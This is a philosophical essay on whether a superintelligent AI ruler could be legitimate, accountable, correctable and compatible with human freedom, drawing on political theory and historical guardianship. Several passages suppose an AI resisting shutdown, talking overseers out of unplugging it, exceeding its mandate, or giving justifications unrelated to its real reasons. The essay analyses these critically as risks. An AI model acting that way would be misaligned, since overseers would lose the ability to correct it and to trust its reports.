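A city that handed its health service to a superintelligence might judge it by waiting times. But waiting times could fall only because the system discouraged people with vague symptoms from asking for help. The city could switch to life expectancy, but that changes slowly and depends on much besides hospitals. It could instead use a set of blood tests that predicts life expectancy, but the tests might stop predicting it once the system started trying to improve the scores. Whether they would is a difficult medical question, and the system knows more medicine than anyone else, so the city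 would have to rely on the system to judge whether the tests were still a good measure of its performance.

A ruler whose reasoning cannot be checked may still produce good results. But a benevolent ruler and a skilled deceiver might look the same to everyone they ruled, and people would then have the same grounds for obeying either. One could still say that a good ruler is legitimate whether or not anyone can know it is good, but that kind of legitimacy would not help people decide whether to obey.

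### Reasons that nobody can follow

John Rawls would object to a ruler whose reasoning cannot be checked, even if people could measure the results perfectly. He held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. The use of that power must also be justifiable by reasons accessible to every citizen, which he called "public reason".

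Rost distinguishes two obstacles to checking a ruler's reasoning. Reasoning is opaque if people lack the means to see it, which better research tools or more disclosure might fix. It is incomprehensible if people couldn't follow it even with full access. A judge's 200-page opinion may be hard to read, but it is neither opaque nor incomprehensible, because a patient reader could follow it.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, to inform sentences but not to determine them. It also required warnings about the program's limits. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, but its developer kept its workings a trade secret. Journalists had found large racial disparities in its predictions, and later research found that untrained volunteers with very little information predicted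 reoffending just as well. Rost points out that the court could not overcome even this simple kind of opacity and settled for warnings because it couldn't compel disclosure.

Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be incomprehensible, because an agent that reasoned only in ways people could follow would lose its advantage over them. But an agent might find an answer by methods nobody understands and then justify it in terms people understand, much as a judge may reach a verdict by instinct and then write an opinion. The danger is that the stated justification might have little to do with the agent's real reasons, though this matters less if the justification is good enough on its own.

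Fiduciary theories of government are less demanding than public reason. The legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent argues that a state's authority comes from its obligation to its people, which is like a trustee's obligation to a beneficiary. Beneficiaries need not choose their trustee or understand every decision, but the trustee must act in their interest, and it must be possible to end the arrangement. Rost finds this theory the most favorable to rule by AI, but also the one most weakened by a radical gap in capability, since people who can't judge a trustee's performance won't know when to end its appointment.

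### Six conditions and how they fail

Rost combines these concerns with several others into six necessary conditions, so a proposal that fails any one of them is inadequate. Rost applies each condition to an existing institution and then to a hypothetical superintelligence that holds one limited office and at least tries to carry out its mandate.

| Condition | What it requires | Existing case | Under a radical gap |
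|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible basis for the right to rule | COMPAS | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can see what the ruler does, demand reasons and impose penalties | Central banks | Fails, though better technology might help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the ruler or shut it down | Roman dictators | Unsolved, though better technology might help |
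| Non-domination | People can effectively contest the ruler's decisions | European Commission | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | The ruler decides only what lower levels of government can't handle | EU "yellow card" | Fails, though better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Government keeps working if the ruler fails | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, though better institutions might help |

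Roman dictators held full power during emergencies, but for at most six months. Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes this restraint to the dictators' limited advantage over everyone else, the expectations of their society and the consequences of refusing to leave. Emergency powers have tended to outlast the emergency when those conditions weakened.

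The yellow card is a much weaker check. It lets national parliaments object that a proposed EU law concerns something member states should handle themselves. If parliaments with a third of the votes object within eight weeks, the European Commission has to review the proposal, but may then keep it unchanged. Twelve parliaments triggered it for the first time in 2012, over a proposed regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission did not accept their objections but withdrew the proposal anyway, saying it lacked support among governments in the Council.

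A much more capable ruler would make a check like this harder to maintain, because it could truthfully say that it would do better in one area after another. Rost describes several ways its limited office could grow. Legislatures might give it more powers because it had used the first ones well, or it might exceed its mandate in a crisis and receive approval afterwards. The boundaries between policy areas are also vague. Even if every extension were democratic, together they could leave little for lower levels of government to decide.

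In Rost's analysis, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination fail together because all three depend on people judging the ruler well enough to understand its reasons, assess its performance and recognise which decisions to contest. Subsidiarity, corrigibility and resilience each fail for a separate reason.

This finding is partly true by definition, because Rost calls a gap radical when it is wide enough to degrade the checks that work across a bounded one. Its more informative claim is that such different checks depend on the same ability. That seems right for demanding explanations and contesting decisions, but less so for penalties. People can switch off a machine they don't understand, provided it can't stop them, and whether it can stop them depends on power rather than comprehension. Overseers with a working off switch would therefore keep one check, though they might not know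 when to use it.

### Laws that people could not follow

The doctor on the plane has complicated reasons but gives simple orders, whereas a superintelligence's orders might be complicated too. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) considers what would happen if AI systems wrote, interpreted and enforced the law. A Brazilian city government already used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to do so nationally.

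Kolt describes several ways such laws could stop working as laws. New rules might appear faster than people could learn them. Courts might give their reasons in a form that only other machines could read. A law might require people to guard against more risks than any human could track. Rules might also adjust themselves continuously, so nobody could look up in advance what they required. Kolt argues that rules of this last kind would be the arbitrary power that the rule of law exists to prevent, rather than law.

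Laws like these would fail Raz's test even if every one were wise. An authority has to help people who try to follow its directives, and people can't follow a directive they don't know or can't carry out. A ruler that wanted authority in Raz's sense would have to give instructions people could use, and would probably lose some of its advantage by doing so. For example, a speed limit that changed every second for each car might save more lives than a fixed one, but drivers couldn't obey it by themselves.

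People's cars could obey the law for them, but then the law would no longer guide people, and they would lose the option of breaking it. Kolt worries that AI could make enforcement nearly perfect, which would rule out civil disobedience and might mean people are punished before they can challenge a law in court. It would also make results harder to judge, because people learn something about a bad law when others break it and nothing terrible happens.

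### Can people get their judgement back?

Rost suggests limiting an AI ruler to areas where people can judge it by outcomes. The regress does stop at outcomes that people can see for themselves and care about for their own sake, such as whether their children are alive.

But they may not know whether the ruler deserves the credit. Raz's thesis is comparative, so people need to know how they would have done without the ruler. They could find out if some regions kept governing themselves, especially if a lottery decided which ones. If the ruler governed everyone, they would have nothing to compare it with. Rare events would be hard to judge in any case, because a ruler that prevented one war every century would look just like a ruler that prevented none for most people's lives. People also can't tell from outcomes how much freedom to give up for a longer life, and those who disagree about that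 will disagree about whether the ruler is doing well.

Rival AI advisers could help with some of this. Kolt notes that AI systems have safety-tested other AI systems for several years. If three advisers each independently miss 10% of the ruler's serious mistakes, all three will miss only one mistake in a thousand. But Kolt expects most AI agents that work on law to run on a handful of underlying models, so they would share many flaws. If the three advisers had identical blind spots, they would all miss the same 10% of mistakes, and people would be no safer than with one adviser, even though the advisers' agreement would reassure them.

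Disagreement between advisers is more useful, because people who can't tell which adviser is right can still see that they disagree, and can delay a decision until they know more. This works only if delay does little harm and the advisers don't raise false alarms for reasons of their own. If people have to choose which adviser to believe, they again face Viehoff's problem of recognising the expert. He thinks another expert's recommendation doesn't solve that problem in moral matters.

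Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be an extreme example, but some problems in government are like this too. A machine might produce a national railway timetable that no human planner could have found, and a simple program could confirm that no two trains ever need the same track and that every town gets an hourly service. Nobody would have to understand how the machine did it. On problems like this, people could still judge a more capable ruler without losing most of the benefit of its ability.

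However, they could judge it only by the requirements they had written down. Mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis exactly without being able to prove it, but the timetable program would not check whether the trains run too late for night-shift workers unless someone had included that requirement. For a policy on schools or policing, most of the political argument would be about which requirements to include. If people asked the machine to choose those too, they would again be relying on judgement they couldn't check.

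## Is a benevolent superior still a master?

Even people who could check all of a ruler's decisions and found them excellent might not be free. Philosophers who think this usually start with the example of a slave who has a kind master. The master gives no orders, never punishes the slave, and lets him marry, travel and work as he pleases. But the master could change any of this tomorrow, and nobody would stop him.

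On one common view, freedom is non-interference, so people are free as long as nobody obstructs their choices. By that standard, a slave whose master leaves him alone is about as free as most citizens, for as long as the master continues to do so. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defends an older view, which he traces to the Roman republic, that freedom is non-domination. On this view, the slave is unfree because he can do what he likes only with his master's permission.

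According to Pettit, an agent interferes with someone's choice by removing an option, making it more burdensome, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. The agent dominates that person if it can interfere more or less at will, even if it never does. Pettit is most concerned with domination over "basic liberties", such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. People have enough protection if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, a standard he calls the eyeball test.

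Interference isn't always domination. Suppose a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only a day after he asks. If he asks for it one evening and she refuses to return it until the next, she interferes with his choice, but on his terms. Republican theorists hope that laws can interfere with citizens in the same way.

A single citizen can't set the terms for a whole state, so Pettit asks what citizens could do together. They would have to be able to stop the state from keeping them from leaving, singling out individuals, or choosing laws without regard to their views. That requires a right to leave, independent courts that apply the same laws to everyone, elections, and freedom to contest decisions between elections. If the state then builds a prison near someone's house, that person should have reason to think it was tough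 luck and would have happened even if the authorities bore them no ill will. Citizens must be able to uphold these limits themselves, because a state that observed them only out of decency could stop doing so.

### The argument against a friendly superintelligence

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even the lucky outcome would be a disaster, because the pets of kind owners are still pets. His argument goes roughly like this:

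1. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their important choices at will and they can't stop it.
2. A far more capable ruler could interfere in its subjects' choices at will.
3. Its subjects couldn't stop it.
4. So it would dominate them, however well it treated them.

A ruler that asked people what they wanted before it acted would still be a master. Sparrow thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers have to persuade people, and people can check them if they fail, ultimately by overthrowing them.

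The third premise is the most open to doubt. Sparrow takes it from writers on superintelligence, who mostly assume that such a system could defeat any attempt to limit it. But capability doesn't guarantee power. People could unplug even a brilliant machine if it ran on one computer in a locked room. However, Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference, so a machine that could only talk might still dominate people, especially if it could talk them out of unplugging it. Rost adds that a legal right to override the ruler is worth little if nobody can exercise it in practice.

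### Does the superior have to be a person?

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks republicans misdescribe what is wrong with slavery. In his view, the main wrong is that one person stands below another in a social hierarchy. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, writes that only natural individuals can be inferior or superior to each other. Citizens can rank below the state's officials, though not below the state itself, because, as Pettit quotes him, the state is "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people".

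An AI might rule without any person controlling it. Its subjects would then all be equally powerless and none would have another person as a master, which could make the AI less objectionable than a king. But if a company's executives could retrain it or give it secret instructions, everyone else would rank below them. On Kolodny's view, it therefore matters a great deal who can alter the system.

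People might rank below the machine too. Kolodny's restriction of superiors to people seems natural when it excludes states and companies, which nobody meets. But people would talk to an AI ruler, ask it for favours and perhaps try to flatter it. Kolodny traces our dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of social animals, which don't include machines, but this might explain only where the feeling came from. He also allows that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable for other reasons, even if a machine can't be a superior.

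Pettit objects that Kolodny's standard makes subordination too easy to end. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law and customs of the time give Torvald power over his wife Nora. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, Torvald could stop subordinating Nora just by having enough goodwill and regretting his power, and Nora could end her subordination by refusing to defer to him. Pettit thinks the law must change for her subordination to end.

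### Could any crowd be a master?

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that nobody could ever be free from domination. He imagines a slave with three benevolent masters, none of them strong enough to interfere with him alone, though any two could do it together. The slave does what he wants only with their joint permission, so if one benevolent master dominates him, three should as well. But everyone who lives among other people is in much the same position, since a large enough group could always join together to interfere with them.

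The state can protect people from gangs, but then something has to control the state. Pettit argues that the people can do this by resisting it together. Simpson replies that a people able to do that could also crush any individual it chose, so citizens always have a master, either the state or each other.

In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) answer with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could become able to attack her by teaming up, but they aren't able to now. Even if two of them wanted to, neither would know about the other, they would have no plan, and it would be risky to ask around. By contrast, if all the white customers in a café in the early twentieth-century American South knew that they would back whoever told a Black customer to leave, they dominated him even if nobody said a word.

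Pettit similarly argues that citizens collectively can have settled ways of voting out a government without having any for persecuting one of their neighbours. Drivers, likewise, can avoid collisions together because they all know the rules of the road, but those rules don't give them a shared plan for attacking cyclists.

This works well for the jogger but less well for the slave, whose three masters could easily agree to act together. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave might have reason to fear the masters, but attribute this to the probability that they will form a team rather than to any power they already have. Moen, in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks republican freedom may be possible but finds its demand for protection too vague to say definitely.

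The reply doesn't help a much more capable ruler, which wouldn't need an accomplice. It also shows how such a ruler could weaken its subjects. To resist, they would need to have a plan and know that others would join in, and an agent very good at influencing people might be able to prevent both.

Simpson concludes that freedom must depend partly on other people's virtue. If so, perhaps a virtuous superintelligence wouldn't threaten freedom. But relying on many people's virtue is safer than relying on one ruler's. If each of the three masters independently had a 1% chance of turning cruel, the chance that at least two would do so is about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single master strong enough to act alone.

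### If abuse is very unlikely

Other critics, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think a power to interfere matters only in proportion to the probability that someone will use it. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but spends his days foraging and meditating. It seems odd to say that he makes them less free.

Republicans answer that the slave could then make himself freer by flattering his master, since flattery makes interference less likely. A defender of the probability view can reply that the slave isn't free if he has to flatter, because he can't be rude without being punished. This is a good reply if the master would punish rudeness, but it doesn't apply if he would put up with anything, and the two sides disagree about that case. Pettit thinks the slave has reason to be concerned about being under someone's power as well as about the chance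 of harm, however small that chance becomes. His critics think only the chance of harm gives him reason for concern.

A permanent ruler would be worrying even on the probability view. A 0.1% chance each year that the ruler turned on its subjects would add up to almost 10% over a century. Its subjects would also struggle to find out whether the true figure was 0.1% or 5%. So people who hold this view also have reason to want checks, though they could give up the checks if they had good enough evidence of the ruler's goodwill.

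### A ruler that cannot want to interfere

Sparrow thinks an AI system that never wanted to harm people would still dominate them, since it could harm them if it wanted to. He grants that people would be free if the system's design made it impossible for it to want to harm them. But he doubts that anyone could build such a system, or that something whose desires were limited in this way would be a genuine agent.

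Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, isn't persuaded by the doubt about agency, since most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents. According to Simpson, Pettit has also allowed that an inner obstacle can protect others if it disables someone the way a phobia does. A master who merely disapproves of whipping still dominates his slave, but one with a phobia of whips may not, at least as far as whipping goes.

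It is hard to say where conscience ends and phobia begins, but people can sometimes argue themselves out of a moral conviction, while a phobia tends to survive argument. For an AI system to count as incapable, its limits would probably have to survive its own reasoning, its changes to itself, and others' attempts to retrain it. But then nobody could correct its mistakes. Sparrow points out that its fixed idea of people's interests could come to differ from their own.

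Luck's main argument is that we might sometimes want a master. He imagines humanity becoming so decadent that it sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. A friendly AI that could never act against human interests would let this happen, while a friendly AI able to act against them would stop it. Luck prefers the second, and concludes that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing can dominate us for the right reasons. He adds that if Sparrow's argument worked, we should also hope that God doesn't exist.

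The alien example shows that other things can outweigh freedom from domination. But the example is about stopping people from hurting others, so it gives much weaker support to a ruler that overrides people for their own good. Luck isn't particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

### Accepting correction

A powerful ruler could also try to remove the objection by binding itself to let the people it rules correct it or shut it down. Such a ruler would be corrigible, either because it couldn't resist or because it chose not to. An agent with almost any aim has some reason to resist shutdown, since it can't pursue the aim once it is off.

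Rost suggests that a very capable agent might, on reflection, accept correction because keeping people's trust helps it govern. But its acceptance would then depend on its own judgement, and it would be most tempted to refuse when it felt sure that people were making a terrible mistake. If the agent was actually the one making the mistake, people would most need it to accept correction then.

For republicans, a ruler that could resist correction but chooses not to has only promised restraint. Lovett and Pettit agree with Simpson that self-restraint, however virtuous, is not external control. Kolodny's view may be more generous to such a ruler. He thinks officials can stop being their citizens' superiors if they act for impersonal reasons, live under their own laws and answer to the public. Pettit suspects that, on Kolodny's view, it would be enough for officials to do this voluntarily.

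Cincinnatus, the Roman dictator who resigned after sixteen days, is the usual example of a ruler who gave power back. The historian Livy, who wrote more than four centuries later and whose account is probably part legend, reports that Cincinnatus would have resigned sooner but stayed to see the conviction of a man whose testimony had driven Cincinnatus's son into exile. The tribunes might have blocked the trial but were too afraid of him, so even Cincinnatus failed the eyeball test while he held office.

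His return depended on more than his character. His soldiers were citizens who had brought food for five days and had farms to go back to, so he would have struggled to hold Rome with them. Once the six months were up, a dictator was an ordinary citizen again, and his enemies could prosecute him. In 362 BC, by Cicero's account, a tribune prosecuted Lucius Manlius for adding a few days to his dictatorship, but dropped the case after Manlius's son threatened to kill him.

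Like Cincinnatus, Sulla gave up the dictatorship and retired. But Sulla had taken Rome in a civil war, with legions loyal to him personally, and his dictatorship had no time limit. Nobody could have made him leave in 82 BC, whereas Cincinnatus would have faced serious resistance if he had refused to go. Julius Caesar, who also had loyal legions, became dictator for life in 44 BC, and senators had to kill him to remove him.

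Self-binding therefore removes domination only if it changes what the ruler is able to do. A machine would meet this condition if it gave people the only switch to its power supply and couldn't take it back, but not if it kept control of the switch and promised to turn itself off on request. Even after giving up the switch, the machine might persuade whoever held it never to use it, and the greater the machine's advantage over them, the harder it would be for them to know whether they were still free to refuse.

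A promise can still be useful if people can tell when the ruler breaks it. Romans could tell whether a dictator had exceeded his term by counting the days, even if they knew nothing about war. A superintelligence that promised to stop for an hour every month, at a time its subjects chose, would give them a similar test. If it refused, they would know they had a master, although they might no longer be able to remove it.

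## Does a large gap in ability turn competent adults into wards?

Many people who dislike the idea of a kind master still accept that some adults need a guardian. Suppose a widower with dementia keeps sending money to strangers who phone him. After hearing from his doctor and family, a court puts his daughter in charge of his bank account. She controls part of his life without his consent, though few people would call her a tyrant. But if she may do this because she manages money so much better than he does, a superintelligence could claim the same right over her.

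In a chapter of *Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Wikler considers people whose intelligence has been raised by technology. They are as far above today's average adult as that adult is above someone now regarded as mentally incompetent. The law may stop incompetent adults from voting, making some financial decisions or moving about freely, and Wikler asks whether the enhanced could rightly restrict the rest of us in the same way. According to *Human Enhancement Ethics*, Julian Savulescu and Nick Bostrom's introduction to the book, he tentatively answers yes and thinks the enhanced might even have a duty to do so in some circumstances.

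Wikler doesn't dispute that all competent people should have the same civic status. His argument is about who would still count as competent.

### The farm and the city

In *Future Incompetence*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Wikler's observation that people with mild intellectual disabilities often don't feel slow while they live on certain farms, but quickly do when they move to a city. Their abilities are the same in both places, but city life involves leases, loan agreements and other things that the majority designed for people like themselves. In Wikler's view, the majority makes its less able neighbours incompetent by arranging society to suit itself, and then takes away some of their rights to protect them from the consequences.

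An enhanced majority could do this to everyone else. If the enhanced could quickly read a contract with forty thousand clauses, they might use such contracts to rent out flats, and sooner or later a person of average ability would sign away their savings. The enhanced would then have much the same reason to take over that person's finances as the daughter had to take over her father's.

One could object that the more intelligent shouldn't have built such a complex society, but Wikler doubts that anyone has a natural right that would rule out every arrangement that is bad for the less talented. Simpler arrangements can burden people who don't need them, and according to Streiffer (2010), in a review of *Human Enhancement*, Wikler thinks it might be unfair to the more intelligent if the rest of us insisted on running our own lives. One of Hanson's readers complained about similar burdens today,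 such as lessons that move at the pace of the slowest pupil and warnings on coffee cups that the contents are hot.

But putting a warning on a cup takes almost no effort, and the enhanced could often protect others about as easily. For example, they could offer others a one-page lease with standard terms and keep the long one for each other. They would have a better complaint if courts enforced only contracts that an average adult could read, because that would hold everyone back. Even then, they would have a reason to refuse to simplify everything, but not a reason to take over other people's lives.

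People who refuse enhancement haven't thereby agreed to have a guardian, though the enhanced might also argue that they chose their situation. Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, describes how an enhanced elite could arise in a decent liberal democracy because distrust and bias lead many citizens to reject a beneficial technology. Perhaps those citizens should bear some of the consequences of their choice, but their children would never have had the choice.

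### Enough ability, or as much as everyone else

On a relative view of competence, adults qualify for full civic status only if they aren't too far behind most other people. On a threshold view, a certain amount of ability is enough, however able others become. A swimming pool applies a threshold if it lets people use the deep end once they can swim fifty metres. If an Olympic team joins the pool, the other members can still swim fifty metres, so they may still use the deep end.

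Classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict incompetent ones for their own good, but the philosopher Michael Gentzel argues, in reply to Wikler, that it doesn't allow enhanced people to restrict competent ones. We already follow something like this rule. The cleverest tenth of the population could probably choose better pensions for everyone else, but hardly anyone thinks this makes them everyone else's guardians.

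Streiffer reports that Wikler finds no secure basis for our right to self-determination on the threshold view either. One reason to agree with Wikler is that the ability people need depends on what they have to deal with. If the Olympic team installed a wave machine, members who can swim fifty metres in calm water might drown. A liberal could answer that the team should keep a calm lane open, and that it can't justify taking charge of the other swimmers by pointing to a danger it created. This is a good answer if a calm lane is possible, but there might be no equivalent if the enhanced had changed something everyone shares, such as the money system.

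The threshold view must also specify which abilities count. In *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, Bromwich and Millum (2026) argue that competence consists of two rights, which rest on different abilities. The first is the power to waive one's rights by giving consent, which requires only the ability to value things and treat those values as reasons to act. The second is a claim against interference for one's own good, which also requires the ability to take responsibility for one's decisions.

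Bromwich and Millum give the example of Medhi, a man with moderate dementia who is proud of helping others. He wants to give blood, as he has for years, though he can no longer remember how this differs from giving plasma. He also has leukaemia and could join an early trial of a risky drug. The trial is meant to find out what the drug does to the body, but Medhi is convinced it will cure him. Most people would let him give blood but wouldn't let him decide by himself to join the trial. Their distinction explains why. Medhi still has values, so his consent counts for something, but he can't take responsibility for a risk he doesn't understand.

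Neither ability depends on how clever anyone else is, so an average adult would still have values and be responsible after a superintelligence was switched on. But they might be in Medhi's position when faced with the forty-thousand-clause lease, or with a treatment that permanently altered their desires in ways only the superintelligence understood. A large gap could therefore justify overruling competent adults on particular decisions without justifying control over the rest of their lives.

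Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, would abolish the threshold for competence. In his view, whether to respect someone's decision depends on how able they are, how much harm the decision would do them, how much it matters to them by their own values, and how badly overruling them would infringe their autonomy. This is closer to what doctors do, but it gives ordinary adults less protection from a very capable ruler. The ruler could nearly always argue that the harm was serious enough to justify overruling them, and it would know far more about the harm than they did. Roberts (2018) keeps the threshold but raises it for riskier decisions, which could have a similar effect if life became riskier.

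Bromwich and Millum object that risk doesn't make a decision harder. Someone who can juggle three balls but keeps dropping the fourth can't juggle four, regardless of the danger. A young woman with a mild cognitive impairment may be able to decide to have her appendix out, because she fully understands that she needs the operation to survive, yet be unable to weigh up the pros and cons of an extra X-ray, even though less is at stake.

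Den Hartogh also describes how doctors generally presume that patients are competent, but may assess a patient who refuses the recommended treatment. He thinks this is better than testing everyone. If a superintelligent ruler did the same, though, it would presume that people who agreed with it were competent and require people who disagreed to prove that they were.

### Hanson's challenge to paternalists

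Wikler wonders whether people would object to enhanced guardians on principle or only because they would be the wards. In response, Hanson challenged anyone who thinks their superior mind entitles them to run other people's lives to say whether they would let people with greatly enhanced minds run theirs. The first reader to comment answered no.

A paternalist can consistently say no by appealing to a threshold. The widower is below it, and the paternalist is above it and would stay there however clever other people became. But this answer looks self-serving, since the people who set the threshold always seem to end up just above it.

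The challenge is easier to meet if one considers the widower's losses instead of the daughter's talents. Many people, while they are well, sign a document that lets a relative handle their affairs if they develop dementia. They are agreeing to be helped when they can no longer look after things they care about. Few would sign one that transferred their affairs to whoever turned out to be best at handling them. Hanson's question is therefore hardest for people who defend paternalism by citing their own superior judgement.

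### Support instead of a substitute

Disability law has been moving away from guardians. Courts traditionally treated competence as all or nothing, so a person who couldn't manage an inheritance might also lose the right to decide where to live. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* (the usual term when it was written) defended newer laws under which a guardian takes over only the decisions a person can't make. It argued that these laws give people more freedom without removing protection they need.

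The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, goes further. Under Article 12, people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and governments must give them access to the support they need to use it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that governments must replace substituted decisions, made by someone else for the person, with supported decisions, made by the person with help. A supporter might explain a lease in plain words, go with the person to the bank, or tell a doctor what someone who can't speak has always wanted. When nobody can find out what a person wants, the committee says others should follow the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences instead of the person's best interests.

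Canada and Australia do not share this interpretation, and have declared that they understand the convention to permit substituted decisions in some circumstances. Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019, by contrast, largely replaced the guardianship of disabled adults with systems of support. The hardest cases involve people like the widower, who may keep sending money to strangers after his daughter has explained the fraud to him ten times. On the committee's interpretation, she might have to let him do it unless she can show that it goes against what he really wants.

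Supported decisions suggest a different response to a gap in ability. The person who understands the lease has a duty to explain it, and the person who doesn't still decides. A superintelligence that could manage everyone's finances could presumably also explain them very well. But a supporter can end up making the decision while the other person just signs, and this would be hard to detect if the supporter were extremely good at influencing people. Article 12 calls for safeguards against this. Support measures must be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence and last for the shortest time possible, and an independent and impartial body must review them regularly.

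### Counting for more

Having a guardian doesn't lower a person's moral status, which is how much they count morally in their own right. The widower counts as much as his daughter, and her skill at reading bank statements is no reason for a firefighter to save her first. Guardians must also act for their ward's good. If enhanced people counted for more than we do, they might be entitled to sacrifice our interests to theirs, which would be worse than guardianship.

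In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes three ways a being could matter more morally than a human. It might have far more of something that already matters, such as happiness or rationality. It might have a capacity we can't conceive of, as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. Or it might be able to split into a hundred copies and merge again, so that it couldn't be counted as one individual and nobody would know how many people's worth of consideration it deserved.

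The first of these is inconsistent with how we treat each other. We don't think people count for more because they feel more joy or reason better. Schwitzgebel suggests that some level of these capacities is plausibly enough for full moral status, in which case superhumans would be our equals however far they exceeded it. The philosopher Allen Buchanan defended a similar view in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He thought that improving a person's capacity for practical reasoning would produce an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher status.

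McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, is less sure. He imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person only if this would save about a thousand others from murder. McMahan finds it plausible that killing one of us to save 900 supra-persons could be permissible, and that killing one supra-person might be wrong unless it saved 1,100 or even 2,000 of us. These numbers are only illustrations, but they would make a supra-person count for at most about twice as much as a human, which is a far smaller difference in moral worth than most people see between themselves and a cow.

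McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that more of the same abilities wouldn't raise a being's moral status. But he thinks enhancement could produce new abilities, just as self-consciousness arose from simpler abilities in our animal ancestors. For example, supra-persons might experience other people's feelings directly while also reflecting on them from their own point of view. He says the belief that there is only one threshold of moral status, with us above it and every animal below it, "seems too congenial to be true".

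Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that we should expect trouble describing a higher moral status. If it depends on some form of reasoning, people who understood that reasoning would already be capable of it. Agar therefore thinks we should defer to sincere beings with better minds about whether higher statuses exist, much as a student defers to a good mathematician. But mathematicians don't usually gain anything when a student believes them, whereas the enhanced would be telling us that their own interests take priority over ours, and we would have trouble telling whether they were sincere. Agar concludes that we shouldn't risk creating such beings, because nobody would have to put their needs first if they never existed.

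Even a being with higher moral status than humans wouldn't necessarily be better at running human lives. Its status might rest on an extraordinary capacity for happiness, for example, which has little to do with governing. Moral status helps to settle whose interests should take priority when they conflict, but it leaves open who should make the decision.

### Natural slaves and sacred trusts

Schrag's *The Child in the Moral Order* describes a society that an explorer supposedly discovered in the early 1700s. In every household, strong and intelligent people called the Tluda provide for weak and ignorant people called the Dlihc. The names are "adult" and "child" spelled backwards, and the description makes ordinary families sound like a caste system. Rulers have often made the reverse comparison and described adults as children.

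In the *Politics*, Aristotle held that some people are slaves by nature because they can follow someone else's reasoning but can't deliberate for themselves. He argued that a master supplies what they lack, so slavery is good for both of them. He admitted that natural slaves are hard to recognise, since many have the bodies of free men, and that people captured in war may not be natural slaves. He also advised masters to offer every slave freedom as a reward for good service, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that slaves couldn't run their own lives. In practice, people were enslaved through capture, birth or sale, and nobody tested their ability to deliberate.

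In 1550 Charles V, Holy Roman Emperor and king of Spain, suspended new conquests in the Americas and summoned theologians and jurists to Valladolid to consider whether such conquests were just. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who had translated Aristotle's *Politics* into Latin, argued that the native peoples were natural slaves, as inferior to Spaniards as children are to adults. He had never been to the Americas. His opponent, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas, had spent decades there and once held native labourers himself, under a system that supposedly put them in a settler's care. Las Casas described their cities, laws and arts, and argued that they were fully rational. The judges never issued a joint verdict, and the conquests resumed. In 1554 the city council of Mexico, which represented Spanish settlers, voted to send Sepúlveda jewels and clothing worth 200 pesos.

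John Stuart Mill, who wanted to give educated people extra votes, also made an exception to his defence of liberty. In *On Liberty* (1859) he wrote that "Despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", as long as it aims to improve them and actually does. Mill had worked for the East India Company, which governed much of India, for 35 years. His conditions are stricter than Aristotle's, because they require results and imply that the despotism should end. But the British themselves judged whether they were meeting these conditions. In 1951, four years after they left, a census found that only about 18% of Indians could read and write. We can't know how many could have done so without British rule, but this is a poor result for a government that used improvement to justify its rule.

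After the First World War, the League of Nations put this idea into international law. Article 22 of its Covenant applied to colonies and territories taken from Germany and the Ottoman Empire, but not to the victors' own colonies. The peoples of the captured territories supposedly couldn't yet stand by themselves "under the strenuous conditions of the modern world", so their well-being was to be "a sacred trust of civilisation", with "advanced nations" as their guardians. In this argument the modern world, like Wikler's city, had been designed by other people.

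The League did supervise the guardians. They had to send annual reports to a commission, and inhabitants could petition it. But the commission didn't inspect the territories and couldn't remove a guardian. Article 22 also required the wishes of the former Ottoman communities to be a principal consideration in choosing their guardian. In 1919 an American commission found strong opposition to French rule in Syria. France received the mandate anyway, and in 1920 its army drove out the Arab government in Damascus.

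Some of these guardians profited from their wards. Britain, Australia and New Zealand jointly held the mandate for Nauru, a Pacific island rich in phosphate, and sold the phosphate cheaply to their own farmers. Nauru later sued Australia over the land that mining had ruined, and in 1993 Australia agreed to pay 107 million Australian dollars.

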